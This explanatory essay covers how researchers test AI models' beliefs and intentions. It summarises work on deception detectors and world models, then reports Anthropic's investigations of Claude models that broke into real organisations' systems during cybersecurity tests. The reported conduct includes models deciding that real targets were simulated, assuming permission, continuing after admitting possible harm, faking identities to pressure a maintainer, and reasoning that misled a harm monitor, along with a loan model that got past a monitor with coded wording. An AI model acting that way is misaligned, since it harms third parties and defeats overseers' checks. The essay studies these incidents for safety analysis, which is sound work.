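An engineer can fairly easily check a probe for a person behind a door by seeing whether someone was there, but a probe for an intention is much harder to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss this problem for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector, because each example must be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. Labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and aims at, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

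Misleading behaviour can have a much simpler explanation than strategy. A stick insect misleads birds with the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines to go out, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is different, because she acts on what she thinks her opponent will believe. The owner could test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by looking obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach.

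Smith and colleagues apply this to a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that confirming this would take further investigation.

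Researchers often create examples of deception by putting a model in a story that encourages it to lie. It is then unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or playing the part it was given. The story may also change what the model believes, so a model that gives one answer in an ordinary conversation and the opposite answer in the story may be honest both times.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem and think that each helps but none is enough. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, without asking about its purpose, but they would still need to know its beliefs. They could train a model to deceive, but its motives would be as hard to establish as any other model's. They could collect cases from ordinary use, or hope that a detector trained on simple lies also works on complicated ones. They could also take their labels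 from a model's stated reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider that sound for the models of 2025 but doubt that it will always be a complete solution. Astra makes it less attractive, because a model that leaves incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning will produce deceptive examples that look honest. A detector trained on those labels could learn to miss the cases that matter most, much as a reporter trained on people's judgements about the diamond vault could learn to repeat their mistakes.

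They recommend putting the model in closely related situations, changing what it believes and measuring how its actions respond. A researcher could tell the loan model that the monitor is off. If the model then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest it had been taking the monitor into account. So a tool meant to replace behavioural evidence would still need behavioural tests to show that it works.

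### What an efficient world model leaves out

Even a perfect probe can find only what a model contains. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out how little a world model needs to contain. The paper is about world models that engineers build as simulated environments for testing AI agents, but its result also has consequences for the models that form inside the agents.

Their starting point is the agent's *interface*, the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. An outcome here is whatever affects the agent, such as a sensor reading or a reward. Take two histories of past actions and outcomes, h and h′. If, for every possible sequence of future actions,

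P(future outcomes | h, actions) = P(future outcomes | h′, actions)

then no experiment the agent could perform would ever reveal a difference between them, and the model can treat them as the same state. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all such histories gives the smallest world model that predicts outcomes from the past alone without losing any accuracy. Any other model of that kind reduces to the same one once its redundant states are merged.

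Suppose the robot at the stuck door has only a force sensor and a counter that records how far the door has moved, and its reward depends only on getting through. If a swollen frame and a collapsed man produce the same readings however the robot pushes, the smallest accurate model has one state for "stuck" and no separate state for the man, because adding one wouldn't improve any prediction.

This also affects the engineer's tests. If she used the smallest model as her simulation, the robot would behave just as it does in the building, but the simulation would contain nobody for it to hurt. She would have to add the man herself, which would make the model larger. Rosas and colleagues find that this conflict between efficiency and readability is general. The most compact models they consider sometimes use negative "probabilities", so no one can simulate their states step by step or easily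 interpret them. Other models can be run backwards from a bad outcome to trace its causes, but only if they meet further conditions.

A trained network may keep details that the smallest model would leave out, and it may lose details that it needs, as GPT-OSS-20B's poorly decoded walls suggest. If a probe finds no trace of the man, the network may have dropped information that its sensors supplied, or the probe may be too weak to find it. Training the probe on more examples or using a different kind of probe might show which. But if the sensors never distinguished him from a swollen frame, no probe can find him, and the engineer would need to add another sensor, such as a microphone.

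## Models that attacked real systems while saying they were in a simulation

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations during tests meant for practice machines, even though they had much better evidence about what they were dealing with than the robot at the stuck door. Anthropic had records of what the models did and wrote, and could rerun them from any point, but within six weeks it published two different accounts of what they had believed.

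### What happened outside the exercise

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computer networks. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompts told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

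Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

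| Model | Effects on real systems |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a company's systems in four separate runs and took user data; in at least one run, it also deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database |
| An internal research model | Broke into one organisation's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control program behind |
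| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information |

In all seven runs the models were trying to find the flag. Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did, so there is little dispute about their aim, only about what they expected. The task was to break into machines, and the models did so intentionally. Whether Mythos 5 intentionally broke into a *stranger's* machine depends on what it took the machine to be. In Anscombe's example, a man who intentionally saws a plank does not intentionally saw Smith's plank if he doesn't know it is Smith's.

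### Two accounts

In July, Anthropic said that in most cases the models had a false belief about whether the environment was real. That would make those incidents accidents, as when the robot pushes the door because it represents no one behind it. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It also said the models' belief was arguably reasonable, since they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access and such exercises often include realistic details.

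The July account criticised Opus 4.7 for carrying on after recognising a real company, and said that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. The account also said it was somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three, the research model, was the only one to stop by itself, but warned against reading much into three incidents.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic doesn't claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth all along. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and says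 its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### What Mythos 5 did and wrote

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at about the thirtieth and, within the next forty, decided to publish the malicious package. It then spent most of the session trying to get an account to publish it from, including by searching for a phone number and money to pay for one. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. But a model that sincerely believed it was in a very elaborate simulation could have taken the same steps, so the actions alone don't show what it believed.

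The model's stated reasoning shows that it considered whether it was on the real internet. At action 81 it noted that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet. At the next action it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Its reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified its connections, though these authorities were genuine, and that it thought the date, in 2026, showed that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it took them for scripted characters.

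To test whether the model could have recognised the evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

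Part of this gap is reasonable, because the separate copies hadn't read the prompt. A model that trusted the prompt might start out 99% sure that it was in a simulation. A result three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would lower that only to about 97%. Five independent results of this kind would lower it to about 29%, but the results the model saw probably weren't independent, since anyone who builds a convincing copy of one website may well copy others. So the prompt can excuse the early misreadings, but it is a weaker excuse for a model that kept seeing such signs for hours and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

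Anthropic also found five places where the model responded to signs that its environment was real by writing that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful. The remarks might indicate indifference to whether the environment was real, but someone repairing a tap could also say that the repair would work in a real house or on a film set.

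### Asking the model partway through

A researcher can cut a transcript off at any point, insert a question and see how the model replies. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 run, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that doing so might be dangerous. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went out, around action 1,400. If these answers were sincere, the model was most aware of the danger when it chose the plan, and that awareness had almost disappeared by the time it carried the plan out. Its position would then resemble that of a person who has talked herself out of a serious doubt, which is different from never having had the doubt.

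The model's answers may not be sincere, or may not reflect any settled belief. Late in the run, the software condensed the record of the model's earlier work to save space, and the rate at which the model acknowledged possible harm jumped from near zero to about 40%, although nothing outside had changed to justify the increase. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that the model withheld something from the operators, although its answers were sensitive to wording in general.

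Questioning the model sometimes made it more confident. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it claimed to be certain in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These answers can't all be honest reports of one belief. Even the original 5% would be a poor defence. If a robot thought there was a one in twenty chance that someone was behind the door, and pushed hard enough to crush her, it could not excuse itself by saying that the corridor was probably empty.

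### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Asking the model questions only produces more statements, so Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from that point to see whether it would act differently. This is a test by intervention, like removing the person from behind the door, except that it changes what the model sees and not the world.

In one set of reruns, Anthropic started from action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, and added signs that the systems it was using were real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation made no clear difference to what it did either. The results were similar when the reruns started from action 58, before the model had done anything harmful.

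The model went on just as often after writing that the target might be real, so its statement that it was in a simulation doesn't seem to have been what kept it going. Anthropic adds that signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to say, when asked, that its actions might affect real people or systems. This finding is weaker, because the rate rose only from 10% to 17% and the margins of error overlap.

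A blunter edit had a much larger effect. Anthropic added a line stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model's beliefs about its surroundings therefore had some effect on what it did. One possible explanation for both results is that the model became less willing to continue only when the danger was almost certain, rather than gradually as it became more likely. In criminal law, a person who acts like that can be reckless even if she thinks the harm is unlikely.

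The model's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when the model had worked for one turn after the message, and to 40% after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped. The model may have lost track of the limit rather than decided that it didn't apply.

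These reruns have weaknesses. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the network, and its replies may not have been realistic. The rerun model also inherited everything the original had done up to that point, which alone might have led it to continue in the same way. The edits changed the model's evidence about its target, so the results are better evidence of what it expected than of what it wanted. To test what it wanted by Ward and colleagues' method, Anthropic would have to give the model the flag and see whether it stopped.

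### Opus 4.7 and the permission it assumed

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, assuming that a real company was part of the exercise. It spent most of its run attacking the intended practice machine without success, then found the company, which had almost the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the website and the users in its database were real, but attacked anyway and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

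Opus 4.7's answers to follow-up questions were consistent with this. It answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to enter the system. When given three possibilities, it favoured the one in which the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, giving it an average probability of 47%.

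In the reruns, telling Opus 4.7 that access was forbidden changed its behavior more than showing it that the company was real. With nothing edited, it acted on the real site about 69% of the time, counting cases where it only read pages or data. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was 67%. When it added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

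An overseer who asked only whether the model knew its target was real would therefore have learned the wrong lesson from this case. Opus 4.7 knew the machine was real but was wrong about the agreement, which is the kind of fact Worden wants an overseer's model to include. Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. That question practically supplies the answer, so the concession shows that Opus 4.7 could apply the rule when prompted, not that it had known all along it was breaking the rule.

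### The research model that stopped once

In July, the research model looked like the good example. Its practice machine shut down after 24 hours, as scheduled in Irregular's environment, and the model went looking for it and ended up on the real internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated at length whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and later broke into a neighbouring system that it took for part of another competitor's exercise. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

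Anthropic found that this investigation was biased too. The model labelled 31% of the results as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time labelled 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When asked about the bias afterwards, it was franker than Mythos 5 and acknowledged at least some bias every time.

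Its decision to stop was also partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. With a fictional company's name in place of the real one, it never stopped, so recognising the company mattered but usually wasn't enough to make it stop.

Anthropic points out that a low rate of stopping over ten actions could still add up over a longer run. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions and about a 90% chance within four hundred. But if some runs continued because the model was already committed to continuing, extending them would make little difference. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

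Anthropic also edited the model's stated reasoning instead of the evidence. The model stopped in every rerun when the inserted sentence said that the situation was real, in 14% of reruns when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it said that the internet was simulated. So what this model wrote about its situation affected what it did, but it rarely wrote on its own that the situation was real.

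The model was also willing to give up. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its practice machine. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. It tried seven more times during the run. An observer who saw only the break-in that followed might have thought the model was determined to continue, when it had already tried to quit.

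| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about the target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Effect of clearer signs that the target was real | Almost none on its conduct | Needed for it to stop, but usually not enough | Almost none on its conduct |
| What reliably stopped the original attack | A plain statement that the machine was live | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that this was real | A plain ban from the operator |

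All three produced unauthorised break-ins, but the remedies differ. Better evidence that the systems were real would not have stopped Opus 4.7, while a clear list of permitted systems might have stopped all three, at least for a few turns.

### What the internal activity adds

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated. It used the template lens, which measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that usually come before a given word, and a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description.

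With the first tool, Anthropic found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. With the second, it examined 234 actions where the model had explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not.

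The 19% is hard to interpret. Anthropic reports a matched comparison for the hedging words but not for this figure, so we can't tell how often such descriptions would mention reality anyway. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. And as with any probe, finding the information in the activations wouldn't show that the model used it.

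For about 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the tools also produced descriptions of it "rationalizing." Anthropic acknowledges that these may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. The second tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and says it only weakly suggests a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally.

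Anthropic trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little awkward, since the same assessment withdrew an earlier claim for relying on what the models said. The reruns deserve more weight than Anthropic gives them, at least where they compare the same model under different conditions, because they don't require the model to understand or report its own reasons.

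### Replications inside a real simulation

Seven runs are too few to establish how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the problem that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was much lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

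In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, it accepted that the network was real but decided that the people on it were bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm when they reached that conclusion.

In the replication, though, the models were right that they were in a simulation. Nobody could be hurt, and another AI model wrote the messages from the supposed people, so a model that noticed this may have had good grounds for concluding that it was in a simulation. The replication therefore can't distinguish a model that invents an excuse from one that correctly recognises a test. The simulation was also designed to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. The scores also don't closely match what happened outside the laboratory. Opus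 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22%, lower than either of the newer models.

The habit may come from training. Many of the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on these grounds, for example by using a colleague's credit card, reasoning that the website was a sandbox. A model could keep this habit on the real internet without any wish to deceive, just as Smith and colleagues' dog may whine at the door only because whining has opened it before.

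Anthropic didn't find a definite cause, and the habit became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on. Training a version of the model on more tasks that reward accepting failure did reduce biased reasoning, from an average score of 4.1 for the released model to about 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake.

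### The monitor that read the reasoning

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's stated reasoning made its misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch, although reading such reasoning usually helps. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself an AI model, over the record of the incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left just the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

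The monitor was checking for harm, and Mythos 5's reasoning included the claim that there was nobody to harm. Research on monitoring has mostly focused on the risk that a model will leave incriminating thoughts out of its text. Mythos 5 included some, such as its remark that a real upload would not be okay, but it surrounded them with claims about the state of the outside world that the monitor could not independently check. Those claims would mislead the monitor equally whether they were lies or sincere mistakes.

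Removing the reasoning won't work in every case. The same monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. It would be safer to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ. Another safer option is to check the network connection, which would have shown whether these targets were real without relying on any model.

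### Who has checked

Anthropic investigated its own models, chose the questions and edits, and used other AI models to classify most of the answers because it couldn't check them all by hand. It also has an interest in showing that its newer models behave better. But it criticized itself more harshly in its September account than in its July one. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine that model's actions and stated reasoning, although they would need access to the model to repeat the reruns.

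METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations after the OpenAI break-in. No findings had appeared by early November 2026. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but it relied only on Anthropic's own report from August. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed. METR's report of 5 November concerns Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the investigation.

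The closest thing to an outside check comes from a different incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

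AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that AISI found that the model continued even when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often wrote that it might cause harm, then went ahead. This makes the most reassuring result in Anthropic's September assessment, that telling the model plainly that the situation was real stopped the attack, look less general. Continuing after being told this is also harder to describe as acting on a false belief. In Anthropic's replays from one point in that run, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

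XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If they held back because they suspected they were being graded, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network. But awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse, because it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's replications, the models did harm only when they thought that something about the situation was fake.
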